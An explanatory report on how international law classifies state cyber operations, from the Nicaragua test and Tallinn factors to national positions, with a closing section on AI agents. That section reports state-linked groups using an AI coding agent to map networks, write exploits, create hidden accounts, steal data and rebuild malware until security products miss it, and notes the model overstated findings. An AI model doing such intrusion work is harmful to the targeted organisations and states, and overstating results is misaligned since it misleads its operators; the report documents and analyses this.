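# Legal ambiguity, autonomous AI and state cyber operations, and what expert manuals can do about it

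## What do "gray zone", "use of force" and "armed attack" mean in cyberspace?

The international law of cyber operations governs what one state may do to another through computer networks, and what the injured state may do in return. Nearly all of it is older than the internet. Its core is the United Nations Charter of 1945, supplemented by customary law, the rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it. No treaty deals specifically with states' activities in cyberspace (Haataja, 2024, *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*). Governments have agreed in a series of UN reports that existing law applies there, but they still disagree about how.

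"Gray zone" is a common but non-legal term for hostile state conduct that stops short of open armed conflict and whose legal category is disputed or whose author is hidden. The standard early case is from 2007, when a wave of hostile cyber operations, most of them from Russian territory, hit Estonia three years after it joined NATO. *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (Schmitt and Pakkam, 2024), a survey of the law on when states may resort to force, reports that government legal advisers had no ready answer to whether Russia had used force unlawfully, or whether the operations amounted to an armed attack, which would have let NATO allies come to Estonia's defence. NATO's cyber defence centre then gathered the experts who wrote the Tallinn Manual, a non-binding text on how the law applies. Artificial intelligence raises the same questions again, because software can now choose its own way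 into a foreign network.

### The Charter and the Nicaragua test

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bars members from the "threat or use of force" against another state's territory or political independence, or in any other way inconsistent with the UN's purposes. Article 51 preserves an "inherent right" of self-defence, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs". A state that relies on Article 51 must report to the Security Council immediately, and its right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace. The Charter defines neither "force" nor "armed attack", and the two articles use different terms, so some conduct may count as force without giving the victim a right to respond with force.

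In 1986 the International Court of Justice distinguished the "most grave" uses of force, which are armed attacks, from less grave ones. The United States had armed and trained rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua, and justified this as collective self-defence, citing Nicaragua's conduct towards El Salvador. The Court held in paragraph 195 of its judgment that a state that sends armed bands into another country commits an armed attack if the operation, "because of its scale and effects", would have counted as one, rather than as "a mere frontier incident", had regular troops carried it out. It held that giving rebels weapons or logistical help is not an armed attack, though it may be a threat or use of force, or an unlawful intervention.

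To apply the test, lawyers imagine a regular army carrying out the irregular operation and consider how the law would class it. Cyber lawyers extend the comparison by replacing the armed band with malware. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court held that the Charter's rules cover any use of force "regardless of the weapons employed", which weakens the objection that code is nothing like the weapons of 1945.

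Many governments now use "scale and effects" to identify both uses of force and armed attacks, with a higher threshold for armed attacks, although the Court had applied the phrase only to armed attacks. Schmitt and Pakkam report no state that objects to this extension. The test has a quantitative part, scale, and a qualitative part, effects. The African Union's members, for example, put the duration of an operation and the nature and location of its targets under scale, and the extent of the damage under effects. The Court did not specify in paragraph 195 how much damage is enough.

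### The ladder and the replies

Below those two thresholds lie lesser wrongs, and below them conduct that is merely unfriendly. Every wrong, from the least serious to an armed attack, must be attributable to a state and breach one of that state's obligations. This definition comes from the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (text from the Centre for International Law, 2001), which were completed by the International Law Commission, the UN's body of jurists for codifying international law. Legal attribution means treating conduct as the state's own, for example because its army or intelligence service acted, or because private hackers acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. Technical attribution means using forensic evidence to find out who did it. Ransomware from a criminal gang with no state behind it breaches none of the rules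 in the table, however much harm it does, though lawyers dispute whether a state may defend itself by force against non-state attackers.

| Rung | Example | What the victim may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unfriendly but lawful act | Public criticism, an embargo | Protest; unfriendly but lawful acts in return |
| Breach of sovereignty | Remote disruption of government services | The same, plus countermeasures |
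| Prohibited intervention | Disruption meant to take a policy decision out of a government's hands | The same, plus countermeasures |
| Use of force | Significant physical damage to hardware | The same, plus countermeasures; on the prevailing view, no force |
| Armed attack | Disabling a reactor's cooling, with serious damage and loss of life | All of these, plus force in self-defence |

Retorsion is an unfriendly but lawful reply. The International Law Commission (2001), in a draft commentary on its articles, lists limits on diplomatic relations, embargoes and the withdrawal of voluntary aid as examples. Sanctions also count as retorsion if they break no treaty or other obligation. Because retorsion would be lawful even without a prior wrong, a government can use it on weak evidence, which makes it the safest reply at every level of severity.

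Sovereignty is a state's supreme authority within its own territory. Most governments that have taken a position treat it as a rule that a cyber operation can break, at least by causing physical harm or undermining government functions, while the United Kingdom denies that any separate rule exists. Intervention is narrower. Under paragraph 205 of the Nicaragua judgment, the interference must concern matters that a state may decide freely, such as its political and economic system or its foreign policy, and it must use coercion, so propaganda that only tries to persuade does not qualify. Haataja argues that coercion also requires intent, whereas a state can breach sovereignty, or even use force, by accident.

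From the second rung upward the victim may take countermeasures. A countermeasure is an act that would itself be unlawful, such as freezing the other state's assets in breach of an agreement, and that the earlier wrong excuses. The conditions are strict:

- The purpose must be to make the wrongdoer stop or repair the breach. Punishment is not a lawful purpose.
- The victim must first call on the wrongdoer to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, though it may skip the notice and the offer for urgent measures that preserve its rights.
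- The measure must be commensurate with the injury, reversible as far as possible, and free of any threat or use of force.

A countermeasure need not resemble the wrong that prompted it, so a government may respond to a network intrusion by suspending a trade obligation. But the countermeasure may target only the responsible state. If an attacker routes its operation through servers in a third country and the victim's response violates that country's rights, the original wrong does not excuse the violation. Under the Commission's commentary, a government that blames the wrong state bears the risk of that mistake, even if it acted in good faith.

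A state can also plead necessity. Article 25 lets it break an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and if doing so does not seriously impair another state's essential interests. The article does not require another state to have acted wrongfully first, so a victim could in principle invoke it before knowing who is responsible. A state that helped to create the peril cannot plead necessity.

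On the prevailing view, a state that suffers a use of force below the level of an armed attack, the fourth rung, may respond with any of the measures described so far but may not use force itself. The United States disagrees because it treats every unlawful use of force as an armed attack. Schmitt and Pakkam find no other government that has publicly taken that position on cyber operations. The Nicaragua judgment settles less of this question than its reputation suggests, because the Court ruled out a forcible response by third states in such a case but expressly declined to say what the victim itself might do. Article 50 of the 2001 articles, which forbids forcible countermeasures, gives the prevailing view firmer support.

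A state that suffers an armed attack may use force in self-defence, but the force must be necessary, meaning that nothing milder would stop the attack, and proportionate, meaning no more than the defence requires. The state may respond by different means from those used in the attack. Poland reasons that if victims could respond only by cyber means, an attacker that depends little on computers would have nothing to fear. Allies may help defend the victim once it has declared that it was attacked and asked for help.

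The law of armed conflict regulates how the parties fight once a conflict exists. In that law, "attack" means an act of violence against the adversary, and which targeting rules apply depends on whether an operation meets that definition. "Armed attack" in Article 51 is a separate concept that determines whether a state may resort to force at all.

A cyber operation can fall into more than one of these legal categories. Stuxnet, malicious software that the United States and Israel reportedly built, damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and came to light in 2010. Lawyers generally class it as a use of force because it caused physical damage. Haataja also counts it as a prohibited intervention, because its purpose was to stop Iran from running a programme that Iran was entitled to decide on.

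### Why espionage fits badly

International law has no general ban on peacetime spying, though the target state's criminal law usually forbids it. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Peacetime cyber espionage* quotes the second edition of the Tallinn Manual, from 2017, which says that cyber espionage does not "per se violate international law", but the method may. Whether an operation is lawful therefore depends on how the spy got in and what the intrusion did on the way, rather than on the spy's aim. Governments disagree about which intrusions are unlawful. On the French and Iranian view, any unauthorised penetration of a state's systems breaches its sovereignty, so ordinary cyber espionage violates international law. New Zealand holds that not every intrusion breaches sovereignty, so on its view much cyber espionage does not violate international law.

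That makes the label useful to an intruder. According to one official statement quoted in the Cyber Law Toolkit, a military cyber operation's resemblance to intelligence work is a factor in judging whether it is lawful. But stealing files and preparing sabotage can begin with the same access to the same network. The European think tank interface contrasts political espionage, which the affected states largely accept, with more aggressive campaigns that still stay below armed conflict, such as Volt Typhoon against US critical infrastructure. An August 2026 column in The National, a UAE newspaper, lists espionage among the illegal acts that violate sovereignty. That view is disputed, and the Tallinn text does not support it as a general rule.

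### Unsettled law and hidden facts

An operation can fall in the gray zone even when the facts are known, because states do not agree on how the law applies. For example, a government might openly paralyse another country's banks for a week without damaging any equipment. The Netherlands has said there is no international consensus on whether such an operation is an armed attack if its consequences are very serious but it causes no deaths or physical damage. The Council of Europe counts 35 states and two international organisations that have published statements on how the law applies, so most governments have not set out a view of their own.

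In other cases, such as Stuxnet, the law is fairly clear but the facts are missing. Few lawyers doubt that wrecking centrifuges is force, but Stuxnet's author was hidden, and so were its effects, because the software made the infected machines appear to be working normally. The United States has noted that an attacker can pose as somebody else or falsify transmission data, and that hostile intent may have to be inferred from circumstances. In August 2026 the United Arab Emirates' Cyber Security Council announced that it had stopped a campaign against the aviation, energy and education sectors, but it named no culprit. The column in The National suggests that a victim unable to trace an attack to a state can still turn to countermeasures. The Commission's commentary suggests otherwise, since a countermeasure is lawful only against a state that is in fact responsible.

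An expert manual can narrow the first kind of ambiguity by stating a rule that governments then adopt or reject. It can do almost nothing about the second kind, which only forensic evidence, intelligence or a confession can resolve.

### AI agents and autonomous cyber capabilities

An autonomous cyber capability is software that carries out cyber operations without real-time human control. This definition follows Haataja's account of autonomy, in which people exercise control earlier, when they design the software and set its goal. Autonomy comes in degrees and does not require machine learning. A firewall that blocks traffic by fixed criteria has some autonomy. Stuxnet had a great deal, because the Natanz computers were not connected to outside networks and the software had to carry all its instructions with it.

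An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions through software tools with little human direction. Stuxnet was an autonomous cyber capability but not an AI agent, because its developers had written every step in advance. Some AI agents, such as one that books flights, are not cyber capabilities. A system is both if it receives a goal, such as disrupting certain computers on a network, and works out how to achieve it by trial and error. Mayhem, which won a 2016 contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, was an early step towards such a system. It decided without human intervention which of its own flaws to patch, which rival teams to attack and which exploits to use.

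Much use of AI in hacking involves far less autonomy. An operator may have a model draft a phishing message or fake a voice, then decide what to send, to whom, and how to use any access gained. The AI makes each step quicker or cheaper, but the human still chooses the steps.

Neither arrangement creates a new legal category, because classification depends mainly on effects. Haataja imagines an "AI Stuxnet" that received only the goal and caused the same damage in Iran, and reaches the same legal conclusions about it. But the state can know less beforehand about what such an agent will do. Stuxnet's builders had precise knowledge of the equipment at Natanz and tested the software against it. Copies spread to computers in other countries, but the destructive part never ran there. A state that gives an agent a goal and a network has to judge a range of possible actions, some of which may fall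 into a more serious legal category than the state intended.

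## Where do governments and experts draw the legal lines?

Every government that has explained when a cyber operation becomes a use of force judges the operation by its consequences. Germany, for instance, looks to "the effects rather than the means used". Governments disagree about which consequences count, how bad they must be, and what the victim may do in response.

### The Tallinn factors

Under Rule 69 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would be one. The rule is easy to apply to malware that makes two trains collide, and much harder to apply to an operation that breaks nothing. The experts did not think that such operations automatically escape the ban, since the Nicaragua judgment had treated arming and training rebels as force, although handing over a rifle injures nobody. But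 they had no state practice to show where the line lay. They therefore listed the factors that governments would probably weigh, building on a scheme that Michael Schmitt, the manual's general editor, had published in the late 1990s. The main ones are:

- **Severity:** how much harm the operation does to people, property and important national interests, how widely and for how long.
- **Immediacy:** how soon the harm appears. Slow harm leaves time to negotiate.
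- **Directness:** how short the causal chain is between the operation and the harm.
- **Invasiveness:** how far the operation intrudes into systems that the victim meant to protect. Breaking into a secured military network weighs more than defacing a public website.
- **Measurability:** how well the victim can identify and count the harm.
- **Military character:** whether the operation is connected with military activity.
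- **State involvement:** how closely a state is tied to the operation.
- **Presumptive legality:** whether international law generally permits conduct of this kind, as it does propaganda, espionage and ordinary economic pressure.

Severity is the only factor that can decide by itself whether an operation is a use of force. Physical harm above a trivial level is enough, and mere inconvenience never is. For cases in between, lawyers weigh all the factors together, and the manual assigns them no weights. According to Schmitt and Pakkam, governments would probably not call a highly invasive operation force if it caused only a temporary loss of service, but they might if an operation crippled a national economy. The list of factors is open-ended, and the experts also mentioned the political climate, the attacker's record and the nature of the target.

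The experts presented the factors as a forecast of how governments would reason, not as legal criteria. Two careful lawyers can apply them to the same facts and disagree. Some factors also favour a patient attacker, since sabotage that works slowly and hides its results scores low on immediacy and measurability.

Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked centrifuges at Natanz, did enough physical damage for the experts to regard it unanimously as a use of force. They split over whether it was also an armed attack. Some thought the damage reached that level, unless anticipatory self-defence justified the operation, and others were not convinced. So even a small group of specialists working from the same facts did not agree on self-defence in the best-documented case of destructive malware. They did agree that the 2007 operations against Estonia fell short of an armed attack. France noted in 2019 that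 no state had ever classed a cyberattack against itself as an armed attack.

### Thirty-seven positions

By October 2026, only 37 states, fewer than one in five UN members, had published positions on how international law applies in cyberspace, according to *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026), an article from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The number is growing slowly. When Thailand published its position in July 2025, 31 other states had done so, according to UNIDIR's *Further building common understandings on international law and cyberspace*. Mauritius presented a forthcoming position in July 2026.

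Most of the 37 states with published positions are in the global north, according to research by University of Exeter professor Kubo Mačák, reported in Scottish Legal News' *States urged to clarify legal weight of cyber positions* (2026). Most governments in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East have therefore published nothing of their own. But the African Union adopted a common position for its 55 members in January 2024, and the European Union issued a joint declaration later that year.

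China and Russia have spoken often but have said little about thresholds, and neither has published anything as specific as France or Norway has on when a cyber operation becomes a use of force. China has published a paper on sovereignty in cyberspace and has told other UN members that it may be too early to discuss countermeasures. Russia wants a new treaty because it says existing law leaves gaps. Some of the 37 texts also lack detail. Japan's passage on self-defence, for example, restates Article 51 without explaining when a cyber operation would qualify as an armed attack.

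The legal weight of these documents is uncertain. Schmitt and Pakkam treat them as *opinio juris*, the belief element of customary law. Mačák agrees that they contain real legal reasoning, but he urges governments to state what legal effect they intend. He also suggests that the International Law Commission or the International Court of Justice could clarify the point. Foreign ministries usually issue the positions, but the most detailed French text came from the Ministry of the Armies and the Iranian one from the General Staff of the armed forces, so it is less clear how far those two bind the whole government.

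At the UN, where every member can speak, states agree less than the published positions suggest. In *International law*, a chapter in a UNIDIR volume, Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026) traced the debates of the working group on digital security that met from 2021 to 2025. Brazil, Finland, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom asked for text on the threshold for the use of force, and Israel and Russia resisted it. The group reached no consensus on self-defence. Cuba, Russia and Syria argued that states did not agree that a malicious cyber operation could be an armed attack, and warned against turning cyberspace into a theatre of military operations.

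Schmitt and Pakkam consider that objection baseless, because three earlier UN expert reports had accepted the Charter and the 2021 report had referred to the "inherent right" of states to take measures under it, a phrase the Charter uses only for self-defence. Their legal argument is strong, but the objectors include a permanent member of the Security Council. The debate has moved to a permanent UN forum, the Global Mechanism, which discussed international law at its first substantive plenary in July 2026.

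### Damage, lost function and economic harm

No state disputes that a cyber operation can be force if it kills people or does extensive physical damage. Israel is among the governments that stay closest to that core. It accepts that an operation can be force if whoever conducts it expects it to cause physical damage, injury or death, and adds that "there may be room to further examine" operations without physical damage as practice develops. The US position likewise refers to death, injury or significant destruction. No government has firmly declared that only physical harm can ever count.

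A larger group accepts that the loss of a system's function can be enough. This matters because hostile cyber operations disable equipment more often than they destroy it. Norway says that crypto viruses, which make data unusable by encrypting it, could be a use of force if they cause "severe disruption to the functioning of the State" by infecting a power grid or telecommunications network. New Zealand counts significant damage to "state functioning".

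Several governments extend the idea to armed attacks. CCDCOE's *Self-defence*, a compilation of national positions by NATO's cyber defence centre, includes these examples:

- Singapore would treat a "sustained and long-term outage" of its critical infrastructure as a possible armed attack, in limited circumstances.
- Ireland can imagine an armed attack without physical damage, but only if the impairment is comparable in scale and effects to a conventional attack. It expects cyber operations to reach the threshold only exceptionally.
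- Italy lists disruption of critical infrastructure beside death, injury and significant physical damage.

There is hardly any support for treating the loss of data alone as a use of force when every machine still works. Norway's example of crypto viruses comes closest, but the harm there is to the services that depend on the data. An operation that deleted a national archive but left the computers running would be hard to classify as force under any of these texts, unless the government could show that it had itself stopped functioning in some important way.

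Economic harm divides governments more sharply. When states adopted the Charter in 1945 they understood "force" to exclude economic pressure, and they have since treated trade sanctions as lawful in that respect. Four European governments have nevertheless left room for economic harm by cyber means:

| Government | Could economic harm by cyber means be a use of force? | Could it be an armed attack? |
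|---|---|---|
| Norway | Yes, if digital sabotage of banks or a similar operation causes widespread economic effects and destabilisation | Possibly, if it severely disables critical infrastructure or state functions |
| France | Yes, by implication | Yes, if the economic damage is considerable |
| Netherlands | Not ruled out for a very serious financial or economic impact | It reports no international consensus where nobody dies and nothing breaks |
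| Denmark | Not ruled out, for example if a failure of the financial system causes significant damage | Its examples involve death, serious injury or significant physical damage |

Only France has stated unambiguously that economic damage alone can amount to an armed attack, though Schmitt reports from conversations with officials that other governments share its concern. Finland says the question merits further consideration. Yoram Dinstein, a leading scholar of self-defence, doubted that purely financial losses would qualify, but thought the case clearer if a country's whole economic infrastructure were close to collapse.

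Schmitt and Pakkam warn that this move could backfire. If malware that costs a country a tenth of its output is force, a government must explain why sanctions that cost as much are not. The Tallinn factors partly answer this. A state that imposes sanctions withholds its own trade, which it is generally free to do, whereas an attacker enters and sabotages somebody else's systems. So the two cases differ in invasiveness and presumptive legality even when the losses are equal. But a government that relies on that answer is no longer applying a pure effects test, because its conclusion depends heavily on the method.

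Governments have so far reserved the right to call a non-destructive cyber operation against critical infrastructure a use of force, but have not done so. CCDCOE's *Use of force* records that, as of 2022, no state that had suffered such an operation had suggested that it amounted to a use of force.

### How little force is still force?

Article 2(4) specifies no minimum level of force, and scholars disagree about whether it covers very small uses. The Belgian lawyer Olivier Corten argues that it applies only above a certain level of gravity. In his view, a minor police operation on foreign soil, for example, breaches the other state's sovereignty but is not "force" in the Charter's sense. Tom Ruys, also a Belgian lawyer, replies that governments have repeatedly invoked the ban over small clashes, and that excluding them would remove the Charter's restraint from incidents that can grow into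 wars.

The Tallinn experts made an exception for trivial physical harm. On their approach, a cyber operation that overheats and ruins one office server in another country is probably not a use of force. On Ruys's reasoning, the small size of the loss would not be enough to rule out a use of force. Most governments hold that the victim could not lawfully reply with force in either case. The United States links every use of force to self-defence, so on its view the classification could decide whether the victim may do so.

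The minimum severity of an armed attack is also disputed. The *Nicaragua* judgment excluded a "mere frontier incident", but in the 2003 *Oil Platforms* case between Iran and the United States, the Court did not rule out that the mining of a single military vessel might be enough. Finland considers it "impossible to set a precise quantitative threshold" for the effects, and Switzerland notes that no binding guidelines exist. Germany calls the assessment a political decision within a legal framework, which the victim must justify to the Security Council. A government can therefore be confident that extreme cases qualify, such as a reactor accident with many deaths, but must use judgment in most less severe cases.

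### One threshold or two?

The United States has long held that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence, and it applies this view to cyber operations. Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, restated this position in 2012 and said that any response must still be necessary and proportionate.

The argument for a single threshold is that a gap between two thresholds rewards an aggressor who stays within it. A state could damage its neighbour's power stations one at a time, and the neighbour could never lawfully respond with force. The argument against a single threshold is that it could escalate conflicts. Finland ties the distinction between armed attacks and lesser uses of force to the Charter's purpose of preventing conflicts from growing. African Union members, Switzerland, Denmark, France, the Netherlands and the Tallinn experts also keep two thresholds.

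In practice, the two views differ less than they seem to over a single completed operation. Once malware has finished its work and no further operation is coming, force against its author would be punishment, which the requirement of necessity rules out on the American view too. The views differ most over a continuing campaign of moderate severity, where a US lawyer could find force necessary to stop the next operation, but a Swiss lawyer would first have to find that the gravity threshold had been crossed.

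The single threshold also gives the United States a reason to avoid a broad definition of force. If it agreed that encrypting a bank's records was force, it would also be accepting that the victim could lawfully respond with missiles if nothing milder would stop the operation. Norway can define force more broadly because it requires an operation to be graver than a mere use of force before anyone may respond with force. This may help explain why US statements define force mainly in terms of physical harm, although American officials have not given that reason.

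Besides retorsion, countermeasures and the plea of necessity, a victim state in the gap can take the matter to the Security Council, as New Zealand notes in its position. Three further questions about the victim's options remain open.

Experts disagree about whether a countermeasure may ever involve force. Most of the Tallinn experts said no, in line with the International Law Commission. A few would have allowed a forcible countermeasure against an unlawful use of force that falls short of an armed attack. Judge Bruno Simma argued similarly in a separate opinion in *Oil Platforms* that a state may take proportionate defensive action, including military action, against smaller-scale force. These are minority views, but they would close much of the gap without adopting the American definition.

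Governments also disagree about whether allies may help an injured state respond. Estonia holds that injured states may respond individually or collectively, including by countermeasures. France has rejected collective countermeasures. If collective countermeasures are unlawful, a small state that cannot respond effectively on its own may have no useful reply.

The third question is what a defender may do to the attacker's computers. A countermeasure must not amount to force, so a broad definition of force limits the defender as well as the attacker. If a government responded to an intrusion by disabling a foreign telecommunications network for a week, this would probably not be force under Israel's narrower test, and it could be a lawful countermeasure if it met the other conditions. Under Norway's test it could be force, and therefore unlawful.

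### Can small operations add up?

A single cyber operation will rarely be grave enough to count as an armed attack, but hostile states often run campaigns. The Tallinn experts agreed that a victim may add related incidents together if the same originator, or originators acting in concert, carried them out and their combined scale and effects reach the threshold. They asked for convincing evidence that these conditions are met.

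France and Singapore have adopted the same approach in similar terms, and both would also count cyber operations together with physical attacks. NATO's leaders declared in 2023 that a "single or cumulative set of malicious cyber activities" could amount to an armed attack and lead the alliance to invoke its collective-defence clause. Schmitt and Pakkam find no state that has disagreed, though most of the 37 positions do not discuss the subject.

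In *Oil Platforms*, the International Court of Justice concluded that a series of incidents in the Persian Gulf, "even taken cumulatively", did not amount to an armed attack on the United States. It neither endorsed nor rejected the method of assessing incidents together.

The positions do not state the limits of adding incidents together. France's formulation accumulates their effects, so a thousand thefts of documents do not amount to one destroyed power station, because the thefts have no destructive effects to add. Nobody has specified how close together the incidents must be, so a victim could in principle count several years of minor damage after the latest incident, even if that incident was the smallest. The evidence is also harder to assemble, because the victim has to attribute every incident it counts, and an attacker that varies its tools and routes can make one campaign look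 like the work of several unrelated groups.

### Attacks that have not happened, and attackers that are not states

Two older disputes about self-defence have carried over into cyberspace, and one is about timing. Many governments accept self-defence against an attack that is imminent but has not yet occurred. Most of the Tallinn experts allowed a state to act once the attacker is clearly committed to attacking and the victim would otherwise lose its last chance to defend itself effectively. Australia has adopted that test, arguing that a devastating cyber operation can begin in a split second. Germany rejects strikes on a prospective attacker that has not yet initiated an attack. France requires the attack to be imminent and certain. The African Union's members say the question is controversial and needs more study.

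The other dispute is whether a non-state actor, such as an armed group or a criminal, can commit an armed attack. The United States, Germany, Denmark, Italy and Poland accept that it can. Brazil and the African Union's members require the attack to be attributable to a state. France generally does too, though it admits making an exception for its operations against Islamic State in Syria. Governments that accept the broader view must also decide whether they may strike inside a country that did not launch the attack. The United States says they may if that country is unwilling or unable to stop the attack, but France and Brazil reject this. Brazil fears that the difficulty of proving who is behind a cyber operation would invite abuse.

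### The British view of sovereignty

Most hostile cyber operations are not severe enough to cross any of the lines described so far. Whether such an operation is unlawful often depends on whether sovereignty is a rule that a state can break.

Jeremy Wright, then Attorney General, announced the United Kingdom's position on sovereignty in a 2018 speech. He described sovereignty as a fundamental principle that underlies other rules, such as the ban on intervention, but said no additional rule forbids a cyber operation merely because it violates another state's territory. The Dutch government acknowledged that some countries take this view but said it does not share it. The Danish government calls sovereignty "a primary rule" and considers a breach of it an internationally wrongful act. Norway agrees with Denmark, according to CCDCOE's *National position of Norway (2021)*.

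Austria, Brazil, Estonia, France, Japan, Singapore, South Africa, Switzerland, Thailand and Viet Nam were among the states in the UN working group that described sovereignty as a binding rule in its own right. The group did not adopt that view, and Gronke and Steinbrecher report that Israel urged caution about using the group's reports to settle the debate. Members did agree on the looser statement that conduct below the threshold of force may still be contrary to "State sovereignty", which each side can interpret in its own way.

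The United States has avoided taking a clear position. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2020 that state practice did not show a general legal ban on cyber operations in another state's territory without its consent, and noted that this view was similar to Britain's. In its 2021 statement, the United States said some such operations could break international law but did not specify which.

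The strongest argument for the British view is that supporters of the rule cannot agree on its content. The Tallinn experts, for example, reached no consensus on whether deleting data or planting a back door is a breach if nothing stops working. A rule against all unwelcome access would also outlaw intelligence work that most governments do, as well as operations against terrorists' servers in third countries. The best argument against the British view is that states have long treated unauthorised physical entry into another state's territory as unlawful, whether or not it was coercive, and British lawyers have to explain why remote entry is different. The International Court of Justice applied the rule on physical entry to Britain in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, when it held that the Royal Navy had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping mines in its waters.

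The choice leaves the British government freer to disrupt foreign networks, because fewer rules restrict it. But when a foreign agency disrupts British systems without coercion or force, under the UK's own theory it has suffered no legal wrong and cannot lawfully take countermeasures.

### One agent, three operations

Suppose an intelligence agency gives an AI agent access to another country's networks. The agent copies a ministry's files, disables a hospital's systems for three days without any deaths, and burns out a large power transformer. Assume the victim can prove who is responsible and the agency intended each result, since unintended harm raises separate questions.

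Norway accepts that a loss of function can count as a use of force and that sovereignty is a rule, whereas the United Kingdom focuses on effects equivalent to a conventional attack and denies that sovereignty is a rule. Neither government has taken a position on these facts, so the table applies their published reasoning.

| Operation | Tallinn factors | Norway | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
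| Copies a ministry's files | Not force | Not force; a breach of sovereignty only if the intrusion is serious enough | Not force; normally no breach of international law |
| Disables a hospital for three days | Probably not force | Probably a breach of sovereignty; force only if the disruption to the state is severe | Not force; unlawful if it is a coercive intervention |
| Burns out a transformer | Force; an armed attack is doubtful | Force; an armed attack only if critical infrastructure is severely damaged or disabled | Probably force; self-defence only if the harm matches an armed attack |

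The file theft scores high on invasiveness and state involvement, but its severity is close to nil. Any harm comes later and depends on what the agency does with the documents, so immediacy and directness are weak. Espionage is also presumptively legal. Most of the Tallinn experts went further and held that copying data remotely breaks no rule of international law, however serious the loss, although some disagreed. Norway's government starts from the premise that a cyber operation is not unlawful in itself, so the theft would be unlawful only if it infringed a specific right. Under either position, the ministry's government can expel diplomats, but it can take countermeasures only if it can establish a breach.

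The factors conflict in the hospital case. The harm is immediate, direct and measurable in cancelled surgeries and diverted ambulances, and no general permission covers the intrusion that caused it, but the intrusion had no military character. Severity should decide, and here it is moderate, since nobody died, nothing broke and the systems came back. Under one test for armed attacks without physical harm, proposed by Terry Gill and Kinga Tibori-Szabó, an operation must stop the state from performing essential functions for a prolonged period and be difficult to reverse. Disrupting one hospital for three days meets neither condition. The same attack on every hospital in the country for a month might meet both.

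On Norway's view, the hospital's loss of function would probably breach sovereignty, which would open the way to countermeasures. A British lawyer, by contrast, would have to prove coercion. That may be possible, because Suella Braverman, then Attorney General, said in a 2022 speech that shutting down hospital computer systems could be an unlawful intervention. But if the agency was only testing its agent's abilities and wanted nothing from the victim, coercion would be hard to show, and Britain might have no legal wrong to complain of.

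The transformer is the clearest of the three cases because the severity of the damage decides it. A large transformer is expensive and can take more than a year to replace, so its loss is well above any trivial minimum. Norway states that physical damage to objects "could clearly amount to the use of force". The British approach of comparing cyber and conventional effects supports the same conclusion, since a saboteur who blew up the transformer would have used force. However, the UK has reserved self-defence for "death and destruction on an equivalent scale to an armed attack", and the loss of one transformer without casualties probably does not meet that test. Stuxnet damaged about a thousand machines, and the Tallinn experts still disagreed about whether it was an armed attack.

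Under its single threshold, the United States could at least consider a forcible response to the damage to the same transformer, if that damage counted as significant destruction. It would then have to show that force was necessary, which would be difficult if the agent had been expelled from the network and easier if it was still moving through the grid.

The answer could change if the agent burned out one transformer a week for ten weeks, even though no single incident would be worse. France, Singapore and NATO would allow the victim to add the damage together, and a grid that had lost ten large transformers could fairly be called severely damaged. The stolen files would add nothing to that total, and three days of hospital disruption would add little.

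## How are states using AI agents, and what does the ambiguity change?

Most publicly known state-linked operations using AI agents are espionage, which international law regulates less than any other hostile cyber activity. The evidence comes mainly from the companies that sell the models, because they can read their customers' instructions in their logs. Governments have published much less, and public information about the United States concerns plans more than completed operations.

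### The campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, detected intruders using Claude Code, its tool for programmers, to break into other organisations' networks. Two months later it described the case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and attributed it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

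The operators had built a framework that handed technical tasks to several copies of the model at once and kept track of the results. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people supplied the remaining 10–20% of the effort. It inferred these shares from the pattern and pace of the requests, which at their peak came several times a second. People kept the following decisions:

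| Stage | Work done by the model | Decisions left to people |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Almost none | Named each target |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped networks and services, for several targets in parallel | None in the ordinary run |
| Breaking in | Found weaknesses, then wrote and tested code to exploit them (1–4 hours in one example) | Approved the move to exploitation (2–10 minutes) |
| Spreading through the network | Collected passwords and keys and tested what each one opened | Reviewed them and authorised access to especially sensitive systems |
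| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value (2–6 hours in one example) | Approved what to take away (5–20 minutes) |

The 80–90% figure therefore measures how much of the work the AI did. In legal terms, the campaign was under close human control, because a person picked every victim and approved both the break-in and the theft. If those people worked for a Chinese agency, China would be as responsible for the intrusions as if its officers had typed each command.

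The model also overstated its findings, reported passwords that did not work, and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic regards this unreliability as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The framework mostly used ordinary open-source programs for security testing, and its novelty lay in how it combined them.

In Anthropic's example of a database theft, the model also created a hidden account that the operators could use to return, and the group seems to have passed lasting access to other teams. This complicates the label of espionage, because such access could be used for sabotage as well as further spying.

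### Russian, Chinese and North Korean groups since then

Anthropic's next large set of cases, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), runs from December 2025 to August 2026. One operation, run by a Russian speaker, matched public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. It targeted more than 20 ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies, concentrated in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa, and a complete software kit for a drone's vision system. AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until they no longer did. This automated repair takes away much of the time defenders used to gain when they learned to detect a tool.

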